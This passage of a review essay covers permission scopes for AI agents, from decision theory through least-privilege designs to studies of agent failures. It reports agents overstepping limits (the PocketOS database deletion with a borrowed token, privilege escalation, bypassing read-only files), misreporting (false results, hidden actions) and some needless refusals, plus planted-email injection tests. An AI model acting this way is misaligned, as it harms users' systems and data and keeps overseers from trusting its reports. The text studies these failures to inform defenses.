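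Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later economists applied Savage's theory everywhere and forgot that he had restricted it to small worlds. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition. Savage's remark about chess seems to conflict with that, but a world can be too large in two ways. The rules of chess determine every possible position, but there are too many to examine, so a faster computer helps. In other cases the list of possibilities is incomplete, and more computation over that list won't supply what is missing. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, contrast a manufacturer who designs a soup can to use the least tin with one who designs an aircraft's flight control system. Geometry settles the first problem, while the operating conditions of an aircraft are too complex and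 uncertain for anyone to claim a best design.

Binmore is most concerned with events that the decision-maker never considered, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 for many economists. Bayes' rule adjusts the probabilities of possibilities the decision-maker has already listed, so it can't handle unlisted ones. The decision-maker has to add them and then find some way to judge them. Binmore suggests keeping the old probabilities and giving each new event only a range of probabilities. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that may be black or white, the chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing white could be anything from zero to two thirds. Savage's own attempt at a theory for large worlds fills the second half of his book, but those who know of it usually consider it a failure, according to the abstract of Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds*.

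### When an incomplete list is good enough

Many incomplete lists do no harm, and Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions that guarantee this. They compare someone who knows every relevant proposition about the world with someone who is aware of only some of them. For example, a homeowner in Houston might decide about flood insurance without ever considering a particular kind of storm. Grant and Quiggin ask whether the best choice given the short list is also part of the best plan given the full list.

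Grant and Quiggin prove that it is if two conditions hold. One concerns utility. Let r be the utility that comes from the matters the person considers and u the utility from everything else. Total utility must then have the form

r + u + k·r·u,

where k is a constant and both 1 + k·r and 1 + k·u are always positive. Rearranged, this is u + r(1 + k·u). The unconsidered matters can add or subtract a fixed amount, and they can make the stakes larger or smaller, but they can never turn a better choice into a worse one. The other condition is that the unconsidered facts are statistically independent of the considered ones. Without independence, changes in the stakes could distort the decision in much the same way as Jones's vacation did. If k is zero the stakes never change, and the utility condition is enough.

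A pharmacy delay might make every renewal at the clinic a little less useful, but it wouldn't make renewing worse than refusing. High potassium reverses that order, so it violates the utility condition. So does any other fact that can reverse the order of two choices, including most decisive features. Grant and Quiggin describe their conditions as "quite stringent".

They also consider an outsider who knows more than the decision-maker and could intervene, which is roughly a designer's position. When the conditions hold, telling the decision-maker about further possibilities would add work without changing any decision, so the outsider shouldn't intervene. When the conditions don't hold, speaking up may help. This supports a narrow scope for jobs that meet the conditions. But the conditions refer to the facts missing from the short list, so only someone with the longer list can check them.

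Grant and Quiggin extend the model to a person whose awareness grows over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, the person can look back with a longer list and still approve of the earlier choices, given the evidence available at the time. Someone with a short list can't know for certain that anything is missing from it, but can have reason to suspect so after past surprises. Grant and Quiggin suggest supplementing the calculation with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. A clinic that has had several surprises with one class of drugs could therefore send all requests for that class to a doctor, without knowing what the next surprise will be.

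### The argument against fixed scopes

Together, these ideas suggest a general argument about permission scopes:

1. A designer sets a fixed scope before the task runs.
2. Which facts are relevant depends partly on what comes up during the task.
3. Judging a fact irrelevant requires knowing something about it.

Therefore, no fixed scope that leaves something out is guaranteed to include every decisive feature.

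Suppose a patient asks for her blood-pressure tablets and mentions that she has started using a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes are largely potassium chloride, so her message makes a recent blood test much more important. The designer chose the scope months earlier and couldn't have known what she would write. A scope that opened every record would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the privacy and injection risks. The agent would also have to sort through the records, much as R1D1 did.

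One good reply is that a scope doesn't have to stay fixed. The harness could open the laboratory results once the message mentions the salt substitute, and the next section covers systems that change permissions during a task. This resembles the progress checks that Dennett thinks people rely on. But something in the agent's starting view still has to trigger the change, and if the patient doesn't mention the salt substitute, nothing in her message will. The designer then has to choose the triggers in advance. This is a smaller version of the original problem, though often a much easier one, because a trigger can be far less specific than the fact it stands in for. For example, the name of the tablet would be enough to open the potassium result, whether or not the patient mentioned the salt substitute.

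The difficulty also depends on how open-ended the job is. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that early AI did well in artificial settings where programmers knew all the potentially relevant facts beforehand, and plenty of office work comes close to that. For example, an agent that converts foreign currencies on expense forms needs the amount, the date and the official rate. A designer can also make a job smaller. Savage distinguished between ignoring differences among states and leaving some states out. Hiding the laboratory results ignores a difference, because it makes two different patients look alike. The clinic could instead leave some states out by letting its agent renew only medicines that need no blood tests and sending the other requests to staff.

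Even a small job isn't completely closed to unexpected complications. Dennett retells McCarthy's example of a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. A stubborn solver proposes walking to a bridge, then using a helicopter, and finally objects that the boat may leak. A clinic may reasonably expect few product recalls or mix-ups between patients with the same name, but it can't rule them out the way whoever set the puzzle can rule out the solver's suggestions and objections.

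The third premise is true but requires little of the designer, who can usually judge from the type of record alone that a patient's invoices are irrelevant to a renewal. This works best for fields with a narrow format, since a field that can hold only a shoe size will never contain a warning about a drug. It works less well for free text. The receptionist's telephone log looks like office administration, but it might contain a note that the hospital stopped the patient's tablets on Tuesday. The designer needs to know how often each type of record is relevant, which varies enormously, though Fodor may be right that anything could be relevant in principle.

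Language models weaken the argument in another way. The classic robots in this debate stored their knowledge as separate sentences and had no general sense of what usually matters. A current language model given Dennett's puzzle should immediately point out that the bomb will come out with the battery, although his essay is probably in its training data. It can also connect a salt substitute with a blood-pressure tablet without a written rule about either. Much of what defeated R1 and R1D1 is no longer a serious obstacle.

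But common sense can only suggest what a closed record might contain. The encyclopedia entry notes that a search engine can find every page mentioning both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but recognizing that both matter to the task is harder. Language models can now make many such connections, but not reliably. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, the models' questions missed roughly half or more of the facts that changed the best plan. Those models were able to ask questions, but a later section covers whether agents look for missing facts without prompting.

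The argument therefore still rules out a guarantee, at least for fixed scopes in open-ended jobs, but it doesn't show that such scopes often fail. Referring the patient to a doctor can also make up for a missing fact, though a referral on Friday evening may not help someone who has just taken her last tablet. If a scope led to a wrong decision once in 10,000 renewals, a clinic that handled 1,000 renewals a week would make about five wrong decisions a year. That might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart. The clinic can learn the actual rate only from its own cases.

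## How permission scopes are set and what they leave out

A person or program must set an agent's scope before the agent acts. The oldest method bases the scope on the agent's role. Newer systems derive it from the user's request, the agent's plan or the facts the agent has confirmed so far. Any of these sources can omit the detail that makes an action dangerous, and what happens then differs considerably between systems.

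### Where a scope can cut

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list five levels at which least privilege applies. The clinic's designer could set a limit at each of them:

| Level | What it limits | A limit at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | No tool opens laboratory results |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The agent can renew only after looking up the prescription |
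| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | Renewals last three months at most |
| Data | How much of a result reaches the model | The lookup returns drug names and dates but no doctor's notes |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that drafts replies can't issue renewals |

The level at which a scope is set affects whether the agent can tell that something is missing. An agent that calls a tool with a forbidden argument usually gets an error. This is a marked omission, because the context shows that something is out of reach. A tool missing from the list is a silent omission, and so is a field that the harness removes before the model reads the result. The clinic's agent has no laboratory tool, and nothing in its context suggests that a recent blood test exists.

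Where the software checks a call also matters, and Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off. A check close to the model can take the user's task into account, but an agent may get around it by reaching the tool some other way. A check inside the service that owns the data is harder to avoid, but often must rely on a credential alone. A sandbox can stop a command that erases the disk but can't determine whether an email serves the user's purpose.

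Tight limits stop legitimate work as well as attacks. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They want researchers to report false denials, which are refusals of a permission that the legitimate task needed, alongside the share of attacks prevented. Few of the systems below come with both figures. A false-denial count can also miss permissions that the task needed, because benchmarks usually treat a task as successful if it finishes. The clinic's agent finishes every renewal without the laboratory results, so its scope would get a perfect score on such a benchmark.

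### Fixed roles

With a fixed role, the designer sets the scope based on their idea of the job, and every request gets the same permissions. Surapani and colleagues consider this too coarse for agents. A "support assistant" role, for example, covers permissions that ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

In practice, roles tend to be too generous. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite an analysis which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows held more privileges than they needed. They also describe a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a common type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

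But a fixed role's permissions don't depend on what the request mentions. If the designer remembered to include the potassium result, the agent can look it up whether or not the patient writes anything relevant. Some of the surplus access that worries security researchers would also let an agent check its work.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes keeping the role as an upper limit on permissions, with a classifier to narrow them for each task and a company policy to forbid certain combinations. To test such designs, Noyan built a set of 600 invented office requests, each labeled with the minimum permissions it needs. Revising the requests and the policy together cut violations of the role limits from 46 to 3. Noyan acknowledges that this doesn't prove the architecture works, and gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks lost.

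### Policies written from the request

A language model can instead write a new policy for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that does this. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote rules that barred the agent from deleting any email and let it send mail only from the user's own account, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules and tells the agent why a call was refused.

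The policy model receives the request, the tool descriptions and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It never receives the text of an email, so an attacker can't use one to loosen the rules, but the policy also can't allow for anything an email contains. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy model has to set permissions without any information about those tasks. At the clinic, patients' messages are untrusted text, so the model would write its policy without access to the note about the salt substitute.

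Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It averaged 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion and zero under one that forbade all changes. They attribute the tasks lost under Conseca to refusals of steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it. These refusals were in effect false denials, though a better agent would probably have found another way to do the tasks. To test security, they planted one email that asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because the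 test used only one planted email, it can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The starting policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so a language model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that permits something new needs approval. When one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule permits the forwarding, and adding one would need approval.

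Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved the agents' usefulness on both, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

Progent treats narrowing as safe because it only takes permissions away. That is right for attacks, but the clinic's scope became unsafe when the designer removed the referral tool. The final rules in the Slack example let the agent read the 20 most recent emails and search for one subject line. If the user had sent a correction under a different subject and 20 newer emails had since arrived, the agent couldn't find the correction. Progent would apply a restriction like that without asking anyone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes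 a related criticism, that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

### The smallest scope for a plan

Language models make mistakes when they write policies, so Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the calculation to conventional software. Their system uses OAuth, the standard that lets an app into someone's account without the password. OAuth groups a service's operations into named scopes, such as read-only access to a calendar. MiniScope works as follows:

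1. Before any task, it takes from each service's public documentation a list of the calls that each OAuth scope permits.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If a scope permits everything that another does and more, it sits above the other.
3. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers the plan.
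5. The user approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them.
6. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes and forwards it with the user's real credentials, which the agent never holds.

The fourth step needs a solver because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorize 24 of the 37 calls. Suppose a plan contains two calls. One scope covers only the first call and permits 4 calls in all, another covers only the second and also permits 4, and a broader scope covers both and permits 6. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total of 8, so the broader scope is the better choice. In general, the solver minimizes

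Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ,

where xᵥ is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of calls that v permits. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan.

Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same plans and documentation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest scope in 70 to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20 to 34%. The three stronger models mostly erred by granting too much. They seldom granted too little, except for Outlook mail and calendar plans with several calls. The researchers also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more than their tools needed:

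| Connector | Calls permitted | Calls permitted by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors could modify and delete items, although the interface described the connectors as read-only. MiniScope increased running time by 1 to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked the user to confirm 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The evaluation does not report what share of attacks MiniScope prevented or what share of legitimate tasks were lost.

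MiniScope requests the fewest permissions that the agent's plan needs, but the task may need others. If the clinic's agent plans to look up a prescription and renew it, the solver correctly finds that the plan needs no access to laboratory results. The user then sees a modest request that matches the job and approves it. A more capable model might include the blood test in its plan, and MiniScope would then request that permission too. Whether the agent sees the decisive test result therefore depends on whether it planned to check it. The agent can also revise its plan partway through, but something has to prompt it to.

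### Tools that appear one step at a time

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give each tool a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A risky tool also has a list of authorization facts, and the harness hides the tool until the agent's recorded state contains all of them. Iyer and Babu call this method risk-aware causal gating.

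In one task, a user wants to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent has to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The sending tool stays hidden until the harness records the recipient as confirmed, which happens when the agent reads the original email. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool never appears, so the agent has no tool for carrying out a planted instruction to forward the email.

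To decide which tool to show next, the software looks for the cheapest route to the goal. Each step costs 1, plus a penalty λ times the tool's risk score, which is 0, 1 or 4. Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 invented tasks, using a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks needing authorization that failed because a needed tool stayed hidden |
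|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Next step on the shortest route | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% | 50% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Oddly, the lower risk penalty (λ) blocks more legitimate work. Suppose a shortcut takes one high-risk step and a safe route takes four low-risk ones, and the software picks the route with the lower score. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the software picks the shortcut. But the agent isn't authorized to take it, so the harness hides the tool and the task stalls. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the software picks the safe route.

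Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same attack rates of 25% for the shortest route and 0% for gating at λ = 2. This was almost certain, since no model can call a tool that the harness withholds. The rate under gating rose back to 25% when the attackers' text could set the authorization facts. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and they list a test on an independent benchmark as future work.

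The request and the current state determine what the agent sees, but the authorization facts come from whoever described the tools. This method is therefore the most promising of those here when a request omits the deciding fact. For example, the clinic could require a recent potassium result before certain tablets are renewed. The harness would then offer the laboratory lookup first, whatever the patient had written. But if the designer leaves out that condition, the harness offers the renewal tool without the check, and nothing looks wrong. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that missing authorization facts can expose dangerous tools.

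They also check at each step whether the next tool in a known correct sequence is visible. At λ = 2, it was visible 94% of the time. This measure could catch some silent omissions. If a task's author includes the safety check in the correct sequence, the measure will show when the scope leaves that check out.

### Prices on privilege

In all these systems, the software grants or refuses a permission without telling the agent how much privilege each alternative would require. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent a measure of that privilege. They cite tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

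Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer envelope, within which the agent can borrow more for a limited time. A ceiling forbids some combinations outright. Borrowing draws on a budget that slowly refills, at a cost per minute of

s × Σ h · w,

summed over the borrowed permissions. Here w is a permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h grows with repeated requests, and s grows as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main ceiling prevents any agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing things or sending them out. With one of the three, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the agent can't get the third at any price.

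In their example, a coding agent that has read public comments has to repair a failing build. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together cost 12, because the weights add to 4 and write access raises s to 3. An agent that reads for 14 minutes and then borrows write access for six spends 93 units, while one that borrows both for the full 20 minutes spends 240. These figures illustrate the design and were not measured in an experiment, so there are no results for attacks or false denials. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether models would respond to the prices at all.

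The owner's limits and the agent's own choices set the scope here, so when a request omits the decisive feature, the agent must decide whether a check is worth the access it requires. It helps that reading counts for less than writing, but the ceiling could block an agent that makes the check. Suppose the clinic labels laboratory results as sensitive but not the prescription list. An agent that has read a patient's message and then opened her results holds two of the three properties, so the ceiling forbids it to issue the renewal. Giving the access back doesn't help, because the label lasts for the rest of the session. An agent that hadn't checked the blood test could still issue the renewal. Parkinson and colleagues recognize that the rule blocks some legitimate work, and suggest exceptions that the owner approves one at a time.

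### Permission to act without permission to look

An agent with permission to change an object may still be unable to check whether the change is safe, because the information it needs is often stored elsewhere. For example, an agent needs authority over a storage volume to delete it, but to check that the deletion is safe, it also needs to know which applications use the volume. That information is in the applications' settings. A scope calculated from the deletion alone will leave out those settings, because the deletion works without reading them.

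In Iyer and Babu's list of tools, an agent gets approval to delete a file by reading it, but a file's contents rarely reveal which other programs need it. Scope names can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's Mail.ReadWrite scope doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, so an agent with Mail.ReadWrite can lack some read access.

Another example is the cloud company Railway's restricted environments, which are separate copies of a system that only administrators can fully open. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that other team members can deploy new code to such an environment but can't view its logs, metrics or settings. This restriction is sensible because settings often contain passwords. But an agent working from a team member's account could deploy a faulty change and be unable to see the resulting errors.

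An agent may also have read permission but no cue to use it. If a tool is described only as deleting a volume, the model has to decide on its own to check for applications that depend on the volume.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

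Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then deleted the live volume in nine seconds with a single call to Railway's API.

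The backups also seemed to be gone. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes that PocketOS has all of its data back and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation, dated April 27.

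The token was meant for managing domains but gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed at all. They may partly be talking about different limits, since the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token limited to staging should have kept the agent away from the live volume. But a company's domains normally point to its live system, so a token for managing them might have needed access there and could perhaps still have deleted the volume.

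The safe action depended on two facts, that the token worked across the whole account and that the volume was in use in production. Crane hadn't known how far the token reached and says that Railway's setup page gave no warning, so the agent's context probably didn't mention it either. Railway's API carried out the deletion without further warning for any token with sufficient access, while its dashboard delayed the same operation for 48 hours and let users undo it.

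It is harder to establish what the agent believed about the volume. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the agent's list of broken principles, which begins "I guessed instead of verifying". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the agent wrote it afterwards, for a user who wanted to know what had gone wrong. A model can produce a plausible reason from the record of its actions even if that reason played no part in them. Futurism also considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies on the agent's self-diagnosis. A full log could confirm that the agent looked nothing up before the deletion, but not that it had guessed about staging.

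Even if the explanation is accurate, the missing facts only partly explain the deletion. The agent could have read Railway's documentation or asked Crane, and asking would have been acceptable whatever the volume held. Its view was therefore sufficient in the sense defined earlier, but it chose badly. It had also been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion however badly the agent reasoned. The case strongly supports restricting what agents can do, but gives weaker support for letting them see more, since nobody knows whether this agent would have used the extra access.

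Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. An agent that misjudges what a volume contains can still delete it, but the volume's owner now has two days to notice.

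## What agents do when they are refused a permission

The clinic's agent has no laboratory tool, so nothing ever refuses it a laboratory result. Suppose the designer adds the tool, but the laboratory's own system turns down some requests. The agent asks for a patient's potassium result and gets an error saying that access is denied. If the error is temporary, it can simply try again. Otherwise it has roughly four options:

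| Response | At the clinic | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | The agent tells staff that it couldn't check the result | The patient runs out of tablets while she waits |
| Ask for permission | It asks a doctor to grant access | The doctor approves without reading the request |
| Use a permitted alternative | It refers the patient, or relies on a figure she quotes in her message | The figure is old or wrong |
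| Exceed the mandate | It gets the result in a way nobody authorized | It exposes private data or damages a system |

An agent's mandate is what its user or owner authorized, which may be narrower than what the software permits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents exceeding this mandate, for example by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. They treat these as authorization failures, separate from prompt injection, sandbox escape and lack of skill.

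A designer can tell the agent which response to choose. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access-control system for agents that treats denials as a normal part of the work. An agent that calls a service without the right permission gets an error describing what it was denied. The system prompt then puts the agent in one of four modes:

- **Ask:** the agent asks the user for the permission and, where possible, names the access it was denied.
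- **Skip:** it suggests a way to do the task without the protected resource, or asks the user how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a language model works out which permission is missing, and the user approves or rejects it.
- **YOLO:** a language model works out the permission and grants it, and the agent retries until the call succeeds.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, as long as the user writes the permissions by hand. In the other two modes, planted text could influence the model that proposes permissions. They call YOLO "not secure at all", apart from the log it leaves.

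Asking for permission works only if the person asked has the authority to decide and pays attention. The clinic's agent is talking to a patient, who can't grant access to the laboratory's system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a user who approves nearly everything will probably approve some bad ones.

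### Responses to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do after a harmless error, with no attacker involved. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or fetching a page from a researcher's website, and made something fail. The seven kinds of error included a missing file, a file the agent was not allowed to open, and a website that limited requests. Most runs used GPT-5. The others used models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, along with Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

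In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did something that graders rated medium or high risk. Agents searched unrelated files, contacted strangers, weakened security settings and reported false results. They left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user, including 41% of those they carried out successfully.

Two of the seven errors involved a file that the agent lacked permission to open. In 144 such runs with GPT-5, the researchers recorded 66 cases of the agent raising its own privileges. Of these, 44 came from the 72 runs where the user had asked for a protected file, so some users might have considered raising privileges part of the task. The other 22 came from runs where the user had asked only for a summary of an ordinary file.

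The harness affected the response as much as the error did. When a web page didn't exist, GPT-5 made false or unsupported claims 80 times in 120 runs inside Codex, but only twice in 120 runs inside a research harness called HAL. It tried to contact other people more often in HAL (65 cases) than in Codex (40).

In one early trial, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file held a well-known safety benchmark that included requests about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

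For comparison, Jha and colleagues graded 406 runs without an injected error and found one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. Per 1,000 steps, the agents took 0.41 harmful steps without injected errors and 66.8 with them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the errors, because all 406 runs had succeeded. It leaves out runs in which an agent struggled for some other reason and might also have misbehaved.

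The 64.9% figure also depends on the judgment of a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which graded the runs using categories that the researchers had developed from GPT-5's behavior. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of its behavior labels and 89.2% of its severity ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 of the runs labeled unsafe and found unsafe behavior in 82% of them. If Gemini's grades were correct wherever the two models differed, and GPT-5.4 mini missed no unsafe runs, the overall rate would fall to about 53%. That would still leave a gap with the error-free runs. The 64.9% figure also includes steps that an agent planned or attempted without success, so it is not the share of errors that led to actual damage.

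Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't reduce unsafe behavior. Runs with unsafe behavior were longer on average than other runs with errors, so a harness could prevent some of it by stopping an agent after a set number of steps. Jha and colleagues found that this limit also prevented a lot of useful work.

### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

An agent can also overreach without breaking any rule if its scope includes a tool more powerful than the job needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures this. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can do the job, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The lower-privilege tools go through the normal personnel process, while the higher-privilege ones skip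 its checks or change every company directory at once.

Six of 11 models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Temporary errors from the modest tools, such as a failed connection, prompted most of GPT-5.2's mistakes. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 more after one modest tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. The errors had nothing to do with privilege, so they gave the model no reason to think it needed more.

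Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from overusing powerful tools. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7% after this training, but its overuse of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's overuse rate to 27.0%.

The priced permissions described in the previous section depend on models responding to a price. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran part of that test. They added a short label to each tool in ToolPrivBench that gave its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The cost was only information, and an agent could ignore it. In another condition they also told the agent to prefer the least privilege and to retry at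 the same level after a failure. These are the results for three of the eight models:

| Model | Help given | Used a powerful tool before trying every modest one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| | Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| | Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | None | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
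| | Labels | 5.7% | 71.3% | 5.7% |
| | Labels and instruction | 0.9% | 51.3% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| | Labels | 1.1% | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| | Labels and instruction | 0.9% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The first column of percentages is the benchmark's official measure, by which the labels look very effective. But this measure doesn't count powerful tools used after the agent has tried each modest tool once. With labels alone, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly tried all three modest tools and then used a powerful one anyway. They didn't need the extra privilege, because every modest tool would have worked on a second try. DeepSeek used powerful tools in more scenarios with the labels than without them. Labels giving each tool's response time produced no improvement on any model, so the content of the labels did matter.

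Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but without help it finished only 19.9% of the jobs by any route. It usually tried each modest tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the problem. It only had to try again, though stopping would have been right if the refusal had been real. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to its first error by calling a tool that didn't exist, in 96 scenarios without labels and 296 with them, so most of its apparent improvement with labels came from failing to finish.

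### When the reason for a refusal is missing

An error message often gives no reason for a block. For example, a file may be read-only because someone set its permissions by mistake or because a colleague wants nobody to touch it, and the error looks the same in both cases. The reason could determine what the agent should do, since making the file writable might be helpful in the first case and wrong in the second.

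In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model simulate the user and the computer from that point on. This is more realistic than inventing a scenario from scratch. The agent then had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

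Lim and Neo repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any session, but Kimi K3 still did in 13. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. In another, it changed the file's permissions, reread the rule, and did not edit the contents.

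A missing fact explains part of the behavior, but the experiment can't show how much, because the rule both told the models that the protection was deliberate and gave them a direct order. A cleaner test would state only the reason for the lock and leave the models to draw the conclusion. Lim and Neo also report that in one run without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly recognized that a protection was deliberate, removed it anyway and never told the user, which counts against the missing-fact explanation. Like the PocketOS agent, the models had enough information to act correctly, because they could always have asked.

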